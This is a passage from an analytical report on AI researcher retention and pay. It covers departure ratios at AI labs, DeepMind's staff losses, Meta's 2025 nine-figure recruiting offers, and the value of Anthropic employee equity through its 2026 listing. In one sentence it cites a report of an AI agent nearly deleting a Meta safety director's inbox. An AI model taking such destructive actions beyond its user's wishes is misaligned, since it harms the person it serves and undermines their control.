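Zeki's data are newer and closer to the people this report is about. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. Zeki compiled the data from public information in August 2026. They include research scientists, research engineers and machine-learning engineers, but exclude managers, interns, salespeople and other non-technical staff. Zeki may have missed people with little online presence.

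Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. In 2025 this was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. A company that is growing quickly hires so many people that its ratio is high even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate, which makes the ratio a poor measure of loyalty.

To remove the effect of growth, let *L* be the share of staff who leave in a year and *r* the ratio of arrivals to departures. The company hires *r* × *L* of its headcount and loses *L*, so it grows by *g* = *L* × (*r* − 1). Therefore *L* = *g* / (*r* − 1).

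Zeki puts the yearly growth of research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. This gives leaving rates of about 7% for Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7). The table compares these with the rates implied by SignalFire's retention figures. Three cells are empty because Nolan gives no 2025 ratio for DeepMind and no growth rate for Meta.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire, all staff) | Leaving each year, from retention | Arrivals per departure in 2025 (Zeki, research and engineering) | Leaving each year, from the ratio and growth |
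|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | – | – |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 | 21% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 | – |

The ratios are for 2025, but the growth rates are averages since 2022, and either lab may have grown faster or more slowly than its average in 2025. If Anthropic grew by 100% that year, its leaving rate was about 5%, and if it grew by 200%, the rate was nearly 10%. OpenAI's rate would have been as low as 7% only if its research and engineering staff grew by about 34%, roughly a third of its average pace. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but OpenAI probably lost people at a higher rate than Anthropic.

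The formula also divides leavers by headcount at the start of the year, which overstates the rate at a company that more than doubles in size. Using average headcount instead gives about 4% for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI.

SignalFire published a similar ratio for engineers in August 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with other figures for Anthropic. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* lists the ratio as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), the figures cover a single year. If Anthropic was growing at close to 152% a year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that about 90% of its engineers left every year, which conflicts with SignalFire's own figure of 80% retention. For both SignalFire figures to hold, Anthropic's engineering staff would have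 to have grown by only about 18% that year. Either SignalFire's data missed many recent hires or the ratio isn't a plain count. Zeki's 22 to 1 agrees much better with what else is known about Anthropic, although both firms rank the labs in the same order.

If Anthropic's workforce has kept growing by 152% a year, it has doubled about every nine months, so roughly half of its researchers and engineers arrived in the past nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky also estimated a median tenure of nine months from the company's age and growth. At that pace, no more than about one in six of today's staff have been there for at least two years.

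New hires have had little time to become unhappy, and most of their shares haven't vested, so a low leaving rate in 2025 may partly reflect how many employees were new. Anthropic's rate may well rise as these people reach their third and fourth years, whatever happens to its safety reputation. The longest-serving employees hold shares that have risen enormously in value, which gives them a reason to stay unrelated to safety.

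### DeepMind's losses

A reporter for Fortune (2026) recalled that DeepMind once boasted that no one ever left. Zeki's figures suggest that this used to be nearly true. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it accounted for only 18.6%.

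Some of this decline is arithmetic. If DeepMind lost a steady 5% of its staff each year while its hiring fell from 60% of headcount to 10%, the ratio of arrivals to departures would drop from 12 to 2 even though staff were no more likely to leave. Early 2023 may also be an unusual starting point. Google merged its Google Brain research team into DeepMind that April, and if Zeki counted the transferred staff as arrivals, the merger inflated the 12 to 1 ratio.

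Two of the losses that Nolan describes look less serious on inspection. Specialists in large language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan calls a net loss. But DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 people who left, about 19 of these specialists left and 31 joined. Their number therefore grew, although their share of the staff fell.

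Nolan also reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, have left DeepMind. Over five years that is about 11% a year, close to the 12% implied by SignalFire's retention rate for all DeepMind staff.

The famous departures of 2026 are weak evidence of what alignment researchers want, because the people who left are known for making AI more capable. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June, and Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, joined OpenAI within a day of that. David Silver, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already left to found a start-up, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, did the same with several colleagues in August.

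Zeki also found that, of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. The remaining 40% went elsewhere, some to start-ups. Jackson describes Meta's AI reputation in 2025 as damaged by weak models, explicit chatbots and privacy violations, yet Meta drew nearly as many of DeepMind's leavers as Anthropic did. Anthropic was also growing very fast and had more new jobs to offer than a company of its size normally would.

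### What DeepMind staff say about the departures

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving for large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, and for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also cited low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. None of the reasons Nolan reports concerns safety.

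People seldom admit to leaving for money, but these five were explaining other people's decisions, so they could name it more easily. They also weren't promoting any employer, so their account deserves more trust than a recruiter's. It is still the opinion of five people, and Nolan doesn't say that any of them works on alignment.

DeepMind's work had changed as well. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 believed they were joining a research lab, but were then asked to build products for Google. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's hiring weakened over the same period. Stern's biologists gave up about a fifth of their pay for the freedom to pursue and publish their own research, so an employer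 that removes some of this freedom should expect to lose people or to pay them more. But rivals' share prices were rising at the same time, and Nolan gives no figures for the months just before and after the new rules, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the rules mattered.

The publication rules may have mattered more to alignment researchers than to others. The Financial Times reported that the rules made it harder to publish studies that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, and finding such weaknesses is a large part of alignment research. A researcher who can't publish such findings loses a benefit of the job and some confidence that the lab wants its problems known, so safety reputation and freedom to publish are hard to separate here. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and that its teams would still be able to contribute to wider research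 under the new policies.

### Finding the alignment researchers in these figures

Alignment researchers are too few to noticeably affect any of these totals. Olson's count of about 373 safety staff at four labs equals less than 2% of the 20,900 people Zeki tracked. If 40% of those 373 left each year and 10% of everyone else did, the overall rate would be 10.5%, too close to 10% to reveal the losses from safety teams. The published rate could also be high because engineers were leaving the labs for better pay, even if every alignment researcher stayed out of conviction.

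One published figure covers only safety staff. The former researcher estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August 2024. Across the whole company, about a third of new hires left within two years. If the estimate is right, safety staff probably left faster than their colleagues, as one would expect if the company's safety reputation drove some of them away. But the estimate is one person's guess about a small group, and the disbanding of the superalignment team may explain many of the departures.

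Zeki's treatment of the AlphaFold2 paper suggests a better method. Papers list their authors, and public profiles usually show where those people work now, so someone could take everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind who wrote an alignment paper in 2022 and count how many were still at the same lab two years later. The count would need care because people who write alignment papers often work on other things too, and because a lab that restricts publication would have fewer of its people included. The groups would also be small. With 30 authors at each lab, retention would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

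## What happened when Meta offered researchers $100 million and more?

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers pay packages worth $100 million or more, according to press reports. At least 18 prominent researchers joined the company over the following months, while others, many of them at Anthropic, declined. None of the 18 was known mainly for alignment work, so the campaign is useful evidence of how capability researchers respond to pay but weak evidence of how alignment researchers do.

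Meta was trying to catch up. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed, and most of the people who built the first Llama had left. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did much of the recruiting himself.

### What Meta offered

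The $100 million figure has referred to at least three different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size. WIRED then reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year and some shares that vested immediately, according to The Decoder (2025). Storyboard18's *Why Anthropic’s AI talent rejected Mark Zuckerberg’s Rs 862 crore offers* gives $100 million as the total for four years, or $25 million a year, which is a quarter of the signing bonus Altman described.

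Meta rejected the first two versions. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was being dishonest and said that only a few leaders had received very high offers, which weren't simple cash bonuses. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the reports of $300 million packages false. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

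OpenAI and Meta both had reasons to shade the numbers. A huge figure let OpenAI suggest that people had left for the money, while Meta had reason to give a smaller one so that existing employees wouldn't ask for the same. Fortune (2025) reports that multiple sources confirmed signing bonuses and yearly packages of $100 million. Bosworth also conceded that a few offers were very high, so a handful of people probably did get packages on that scale, with much of the value in shares.

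Ordinary offers seem to have been much smaller. In *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025), Deedy Das, an investor who had spoken to several people Zuckerberg was trying to recruit, said offers started at $2 million a year. Das later claimed that people at big labs were being offered more than $10 million a year in cash or something close to it.

The largest reported offers went to staff at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. WIRED reported offers of $200 million to more than $1 billion over several years, and nobody accepted at first, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). Stone replied that Meta had approached only a handful of people there, only one offer was sizeable, and the details were wrong.

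Meta's largest offer was probably the one to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal valued it at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to Shibu (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*. That would be as much as $250 million a year, but only with the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. The guaranteed part must have been smaller, and no report gives its size.

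### Who joined

At the end of June 2025, Zuckerberg sent staff a memo that named 11 recruits and described their earlier work. Fortune (2025) published the memo in full. The table adds seven others named in press reports.

| Came from | Researchers | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Hyung Won Chung, Jason Wei | Reasoning models |
| OpenAI | Shuchao Bi, Hongyu Ren | Post-training |
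| OpenAI | Lucas Beyer, Huiwen Chang, Alexander Kolesnikov, Jiahui Yu, Xiaohua Zhai | Images and computer vision |
| OpenAI | Ji Lin, Shengjia Zhao | Several of the main GPT models |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Pretraining, post-training and reasoning for Gemini |
| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | Inference |
| Apple | Ruoming Pang | Apple's AI models |
| Sesame, a voice start-up | Johan Schalkwyk | Voice |
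| Thinking Machines Lab | Andrew Tulloch, who first refused | Efficient training and inference |

Of the 18, 12 came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Anthropic was smaller, so some difference was likely. If Meta had hired from the two labs in proportion to their staff numbers in late 2023, there would have been about an 8% chance of hiring at most one person from Anthropic. The true figure is higher because some of these people moved as a group. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai had worked together at DeepMind and opened OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024 before leaving for Meta at the same time.

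Meta also had attractions besides pay. It planned to spend at least $64 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure, and recruits could help found a lab that had the chief executive's full attention. Zhao soon became the lab's chief scientist. Pobar, the only named recruit from Anthropic, had previously worked at Meta for 11 years, as had Tulloch.

Neither Zuckerberg's memo nor the press describes anyone in the table as an alignment researcher. The closest are Bi, Ren and Sun, who worked on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Labs also use this stage to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so some of their work may have overlapped with alignment. In his memo, Zuckerberg credits them with work on voice features, reasoning and coding.

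Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one reason why capability researchers attract such bids. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann (2025)*, a transcript of an interview on Lenny's Podcast, he argues that $100 million over four years is cheap for someone who makes inference, the running of finished models for users, 1% or 5% more efficient. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on inference, a 1% saving is worth $50 million a year, or $200 million over four years, twice the researcher's pay. Alignment work can also make a model easier to sell, but one person's contribution to sales is hard to measure, so Meta had less reason to make an alignment researcher a nine-figure offer.

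### Who refused, and why

Refusals are harder to count than acceptances, because companies announce the people they hire. Tulloch is the only person whose refusal the press described in detail. According to Das, several others turned Zuckerberg down and took jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. An unknown number of Anthropic staff stayed where they were. Without their names, we can't tell which research fields they worked in.

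The reasons people outside Anthropic gave had little to do with safety. One researcher told Goldman that people no longer trusted Meta after it laid off about 3,600 employees early that year. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, doubted that it could build products that experts would admire, and thought a job there might look bad on a CV. At OpenAI, some staff wondered whether they would have as much influence at Meta, though one told WIRED that the reported sums were about what it would take to make them go. The reputation that mattered to these people was for building impressive AI and treating employees well.

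TechRepublic attributed the refusals at Thinking Machines to the start-up's mission, but it quoted nobody who had refused. The co-founders owned part of a company that investors valued at $12 billion, so they could have turned Meta down as a bet on those shares.

Das thought that many researchers would move for enough money, while others were already too rich for an offer to sway them. Under the logarithmic rule, and ignoring tax, a Meta offer of $100 million for the first year adds ln(105) − ln(7), or about 2.7, to the utility of a researcher with $5 million in savings and a job paying $2 million. That is more than 13 times the 0.2 assigned to working at a trusted lab in the earlier example. For someone with $200 million, the same offer adds only about 0.4. A refusal would therefore be strong evidence of conviction from the first researcher and fairly weak evidence from the second, but press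 reports seldom reveal how rich the people who refused were.

Mann gave the best-known explanation of why Anthropic staff stayed. He said their best case at Meta was to make money, while at Anthropic it was to "affect the future of humanity". Storyboard18 credits the remark to Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, but the transcript and the podcast's page on Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, both identify the speaker as Mann.

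Mann is not a neutral source, since he helped to found the company and recruits for it. His remark also describes other people's choices. He said he wouldn't want such an offer himself "if it came to me", which suggests that Meta had not made him one. He was more generous than the headlines implied, saying that some people's circumstances make the decision harder and that he didn't hold it against anyone who accepted.

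Mann leads technical work on Anthropic's products and, according to the podcast's host, spends most of his time on aligning AI. He said that he and others left OpenAI in 2020 because they felt safety wasn't the top priority there. Of the people who spoke publicly about the offers, he is the closest to an alignment researcher, but he isn't a typical one, and he presumably holds a founder's stake in Anthropic.

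### How rivals responded

Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would not compromise its principles on pay and fairness in response to individual offers, as Shibu (2025) describes in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. He said on a podcast that Anthropic assigns each new employee a level, which sets their pay, and does not negotiate it. He argued that an offer from Zuckerberg doesn't mean someone deserves ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He also said that some employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta had tried to recruit from Anthropic but had taken far fewer people than from other companies.

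Anthropic's policy of not matching outside offers was principled, and it also saved money. Matching 20 offers of $100 million would have cost $2 billion, about a tenth of all the money Anthropic had raised since 2021. The policy also removed a reason to seek offers, because when a company matches them, even employees who don't want to leave gain by getting one.

Anthropic didn't match Meta's offers or give special raises to people who stayed. Its employees' decisions are therefore better evidence of how much pay matters than those of OpenAI's employees, who may have stayed because OpenAI paid more to keep them. The evidence is still limited, because Amodei didn't say how many offers were made or refused, and Anthropic's shares were rising so fast that those who stayed gave up much less than the full value of the offers.

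OpenAI responded with money. Semafor reports that Altman told staff "missionaries will beat mercenaries" in a memo that also hinted at a review of pay. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, likened the departures to a burglary and promised to adjust pay. That August, some employees received bonuses worth millions just before the launch of GPT-5. By the end of 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, OpenAI was offering more of its pay in shares than competitors did, had shortened the vesting period for new staff and had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

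OpenAI seems to have aimed its $1.5 million bonuses at the many employees whom rivals might tempt with ordinary raises, since a bonus of that size does not match a $100 million offer. Shorter vesting makes a job offer more attractive, but it also lets people leave sooner with their shares.

Altman had said early in the campaign that none of OpenAI's best people had left. By late July, Fortune (2025) counted more than a dozen former OpenAI employees in Meta's AI unit, including Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. One OpenAI engineer publicly called the departures of Zhao and three colleagues a "huge loss". Altman's claim deserves the same scepticism as Amodei's, and these departures are some evidence against it.

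Apple declined to make a counter-offer to Pang, whose package at Meta was reportedly worth more than $200 million, and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, said she would not match such offers. Microsoft copied Meta's methods and hired at least 24 people from Google, mostly from DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI called Meta's offers insane and hired over a dozen of Meta's researchers and engineers, promising them shares with more room to grow in value.

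### Where the recruits had gone by late 2026

Some recruits left almost at once. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) reported that by the end of August 2025 Ethan Knight had quit and Avi Verma had never started work. A year later, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had soon left, some for OpenAI. Wang was still running Meta's AI work then. Journalists write about people who leave far more often than people who stay, so we can't work out a retention rate for the group from these reports.

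Very high pay may also become less effective at keeping people once they have received some of it. Suppose the same researcher, who started with $5 million, joins Meta and has $105 million after a year. If the whole package is worth $300 million, the remaining three years pay about $67 million each. Staying for the second year instead of taking a $2 million job elsewhere adds only about 0.5 in utility, compared with 2.7 for the first. Interesting work or a better-regarded employer could easily outweigh that.

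Andrew Tulloch refused an offer from Meta in the summer of 2025 but joined the company a few months later. daily.dev's *Meta hires five Thinking Machines Lab founders* gives his pay as $1.5 billion, but that was the offer he had refused. The Wall Street Journal reported that the terms he accepted were undisclosed. He left in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he waited until Meta had launched its new Muse models and assistant, and that his reasons for leaving were unclear.

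Two days later InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reported that he was joining Anthropic to make training and inference more efficient. His move doesn't prove that mission matters more than money, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing. Axios also cites a source who says Amodei has worried about new hires coming for the money rather than the mission. If that worry is justified, Anthropic's rising value has begun to attract the kind of recruit that Amodei accused Meta of buying.

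Besides Tulloch, Thinking Machines lost two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who returned to OpenAI. Fried (2026) writes in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that both left again in August 2026, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta, where he reports to Wang. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. According to daily.dev, five people went to Meta, counting both co-founders and founding employees. Whatever kept the team together in July 2025 did not last long, so a refusal is better evidence of what someone wanted that month than of a lasting preference.

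TechRepublic describes Weng and Zoph as respected figures in deep learning and model safety. Weng said being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. She did not cite pay or any lab's safety record as a reason.

Pay got Meta much of what it wanted. The company assembled a team within months and, despite the departures, had competitive models again a year later. Capability researchers evidently change jobs for large sums often enough for a rich company to rebuild this way, although some refuse and others leave.

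### Did any of this involve alignment researchers?

The table includes no alignment researchers, but they are a small group and Meta may not have asked any, so their absence doesn't show that they refused. Safety staff make up about 3.4% of employees at the four labs Olson counted. If Meta had picked 18 people at random from that workforce, it would have had a 54% chance of picking no safety staff. The share is presumably higher among researchers alone, but even at 10% the chance of picking none would be about 15%.

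Meta also found alignment researchers by other routes. Summer Yue, a former vice president of research at Scale AI who had earlier worked at Google DeepMind, followed Wang to Meta in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* describes the division's director of safety and alignment scrambling to stop an AI agent from emptying her email. Felix Binder, another member of the alignment team, studies how early training shapes a model's values and character. His profile appears on the website of MATS, a fellowship programme that trains alignment researchers.

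So some alignment researchers will work for a company with a poor reputation. Neither their pay at Meta nor their other offers are public, so they could have joined for the money, for the work, or because they believe they can do more good inside the company. The job may also differ from alignment work elsewhere. In a job advertisement, *AI Research Scientist*, Meta asks its Safety Alignment team to develop new techniques, but also to train models to follow the company's own safety policies.

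Meta's clearest attempt to buy safety expertise came a year after the main campaign. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with members of their team. Virtue AI made security tools for companies that use AI, so its staff were safety researchers in the wider sense. Four months later Meta let them go. Stone blamed clashing work styles and said the division was still focused on safety and alignment, according to Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026). Because Meta ended the arrangement, we can't tell from this case whether the pay would have kept them.

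## Did researchers who stayed at Anthropic give up money?

Researchers who stayed at Anthropic through 2025 mostly gave up less money than they seemed to, because their shares multiplied in value. How much their decision to stay shows about their motives depends on whether they expected that increase. None of the published figures on staff wealth separates alignment researchers from the rest of the company, which had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

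The effects of pay and safety reputation are unusually hard to separate at Anthropic because the reputation may raise the pay. In early 2026 the company refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions, and lost government contracts. Its Claude app then reached No. 1 on American app store charts. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, notes that it isn't clear whether such decisions have cost the company revenue. If customers pay for trust, some of the value of employees' shares comes from the safety reputation, much as scientists in Stern's model share the profits from publishing.

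### How far the shares rose

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its stock-market listing in November 2026.

| Date | What set the price | Valuation | Multiple of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Private funding round | $183 billion | 1 |
| February 2026 | Private funding round, $30 billion raised | $380 billion | 2.1 |
| May 2026 | Private funding round, $65 billion raised | $965 billion | 5.3 |
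| November 2026 | Listing at $83 a share, $81 billion raised | $1.5 trillion | 8.2 |

The May figures come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the listing valuation comes from Fore (2026), *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, which gives a company value of $1.27 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). This is lower than the $1.5 trillion listing valuation, even though the share price had risen, because it counts only existing shares, while the listing valuation also includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others.

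MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the price fell to $88.30 the next day and puts the number of existing shares at 13.4 billion. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.18 trillion on the narrow count and $1.6 trillion on the wide count. Private valuations such as the $183 billion normally use the wide count.

### What employees hold

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that employees held options on 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, according to the final prospectus Anthropic gave investors before the listing. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once they have worked long enough. Together, the options and units were worth $232.5 billion at the listing price, or $43.9 million per employee.

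That average does not show what any particular employee holds, because early employees hold far more than recent ones and Anthropic did not publish how the awards are spread among its staff. The total also does not subtract taxes or the roughly $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options, and it does not include shares they already own.

Employees' options have an average exercise price of $2.91 a share. Investors in the September 2025 round paid the equivalent of about $12.50 a share, working back from the listing. Private companies usually set option prices below what investors pay, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the options date from well before that round. At the listing, the average option was worth about $80 more than its exercise price.

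Figures for individual wealth are estimates from a model. The investment firm Hill estimated that 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million at the listing price (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*). Hill also put up to 2,800 people above $10 million, Cameron reports. CNBC's count of people with $100 million was lower, at least 400. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* puts the stakes of people hired in 2023 in the nine figures. Anthropic had only about 300 employees at the end of 2023, so if Hill is right, around half of the 598 must have joined later.

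An alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in its early years, when it was small and did mostly research, very likely holds a large stake. One who joined in the summer of 2026 probably doesn't, since shares granted at the May valuation had risen only about 50% by the listing.

### A stake against an offer

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic had a $15 million stake at the September 2025 valuation and turned down $100 million over four years from Meta, the sort of package described in the previous section. The stake's value rises with Anthropic's valuation, but the percentage of the company it represents has fallen because Anthropic has issued new shares to investors and staff. A reasonable guess for this dilution is 20%. The two private rounds and the listing would account for about 19% if every share sold was new, and awards to new employees would add a little more.

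If the company is worth $1.35 trillion, a value between the narrow and wide counts, the stake is worth 15 × (1,350 / 183) × 0.8, or a little over $88 million before tax. The narrow count gives $78 million and the wide one $105 million. On any of these figures, a researcher who seemed to turn down a fortune in 2025 held a stake worth about as much by the end of 2026.

This comparison is fair only if none of the stake had vested. A researcher whose $15 million had fully vested could have taken Meta's $100 million and kept the $88 million. If half had vested, leaving would have brought in $144 million, so staying cost $56 million, minus any salary and new awards from Anthropic over the same four years. Press reports about people who turned down Meta almost never mention vesting, though it changes the answer by tens of millions of dollars.

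The rival offer for most alignment researchers was probably much smaller than $100 million, and there is no public evidence that any of them was offered that much. Meta's reported starting offer of $2 million a year comes to $8 million over four years, far less than an unvested stake that grew to $88 million.

### What people could know at the time

Meta made most of its offers in the summer of 2025, before Anthropic's September funding round. Anthropic's latest valuation at the time was $61.5 billion, set in March. At that valuation, the stake in the example was worth only about $5 million.

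Even at the September price, the researcher would have needed to expect Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion for the unvested stake to match Meta's offer, and nobody could count on that. Suppose the researcher had $5 million in savings and saw equal chances that Anthropic's value would rise tenfold, that it would double, and that the shares would become worthless. After dilution, the stake would be worth $120 million, $24 million or nothing, an average of $48 million. Under the logarithmic rule, the risk makes the stake worth only about as much as a certain $21 million. Turning down a certain $100 million would then make sense only if the researcher valued working at the trusted lab at about 1.4, seven times the 0.2 in the earlier examples.

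Suppose a more hopeful researcher saw equal chances of a twentyfold, an eightfold and a twofold rise. The stake was then worth about as much to them as a guaranteed $85 million, and placing a value of 0.16 on the trusted lab was enough to justify staying. Both researchers stay, but only the first gives up much for the mission.

People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to worry that it will be dangerous, and also more likely to think that shares in a leading AI company will rise sharply. Staying at Anthropic in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice if the researcher expected very rapid progress, as many alignment researchers did.

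In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration for a stock market listing. Anyone considering leaving after that had a financial reason to wait a few months.

### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI's equity rose too, but more slowly in the months when Meta was recruiting. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in the spring of 2025 and $500 billion that October, while Anthropic's valuation tripled over roughly the same period. OpenAI also has not gone public yet, which makes its shares harder to sell. Researchers choosing between the two labs therefore had financial reasons to prefer Anthropic, whatever they thought of either lab's safety record.

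Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents also let it cancel the vested equity of former employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the term after journalists exposed it, and Altman apologized. Some researchers who cared about speaking freely had presumably kept quiet or stayed at the company because of the money.

Since then OpenAI has reduced how much pay new employees lose by leaving early. At most technology companies, new employees wait a year before any of their shares vest, which is known as a cliff. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported that December that the company was ending it altogether. A new researcher with $1 million a year in shares might find after five months that the safety team lacks the computing power it was promised. If they left then, they would have no shares under a one-year cliff, but about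 $417,000 worth without one. A recent hire who stays at OpenAI is therefore less likely to be staying only to reach a vesting date. The change also helps OpenAI recruit people who aren't sure they trust it, since they lose less if their doubts prove justified.

### Fixed offers and the question about zero

Because Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, its pay figures can't show how much its researchers would have given up to work there. If the company pays $1 million a year in total for a certain level, an alignment researcher who would have come for $500,000 gets the same as one who would have refused $950,000. The policy also prevents the company from paying a little extra to win over one reluctant senior researcher, so it has to rely on its shares and its reputation.

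Anthropic tries to screen for motive by having an employee give every candidate a culture interview. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions vary because the company suggests them to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees said the stock question was not part of the process in earlier years, although posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates were hearing it by 2025. Anthropic seems to have added it as its shares became valuable enough to attract people who wanted them.

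Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors could therefore lawfully make a decision that lost investors a great deal of money.

The question is a weak test of motive, because a candidate who wants the money has an incentive to give the answer the interviewer hopes for. One Blind user reported telling the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Future applicants can read that post, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching and practice interviews.

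Suppose 60 of every 100 strong candidates care mainly about the mission and 40 mainly about money, and the interview passes 90% of the first group. If it passes only 20% of the second group, 87% of those who pass care mainly about the mission. If coaching raises the second group's pass rate to 60%, that share drops to 69%, not much higher than the 60% among all the strong candidates.

Amodei reportedly worries that new hires come for the money, which suggests he isn't sure the screening works. The report is second-hand, from one unnamed person, but it is more believable than a company's usual statements about its culture because it's unflattering to recent hires. The share price also makes it unsurprising. Axios reports that some researchers think their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of AI development, and a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers said that clients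 with a lot of equity often ask what happens if their luck changes. People who think this way want to make as much money as they can soon, but they may still care about safety.

### What the listing does to retention

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the worry in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that employees might leave because they could now afford to. Two weeks of trading is too short to tell whether they will.

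Employees can't yet sell most of their stock. They could sell up to 10% of it on the first trading day, according to Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, and Fore adds that another 35% becomes available after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. The rest follows in stages over the next year. MarketWatch lists release dates from 15 December to 2 February for other batches, about 1.3 billion shares in all, but doesn't separate employees from other holders. These limits, called lock-ups, usually last about six months, but The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that the company was considering longer ones.

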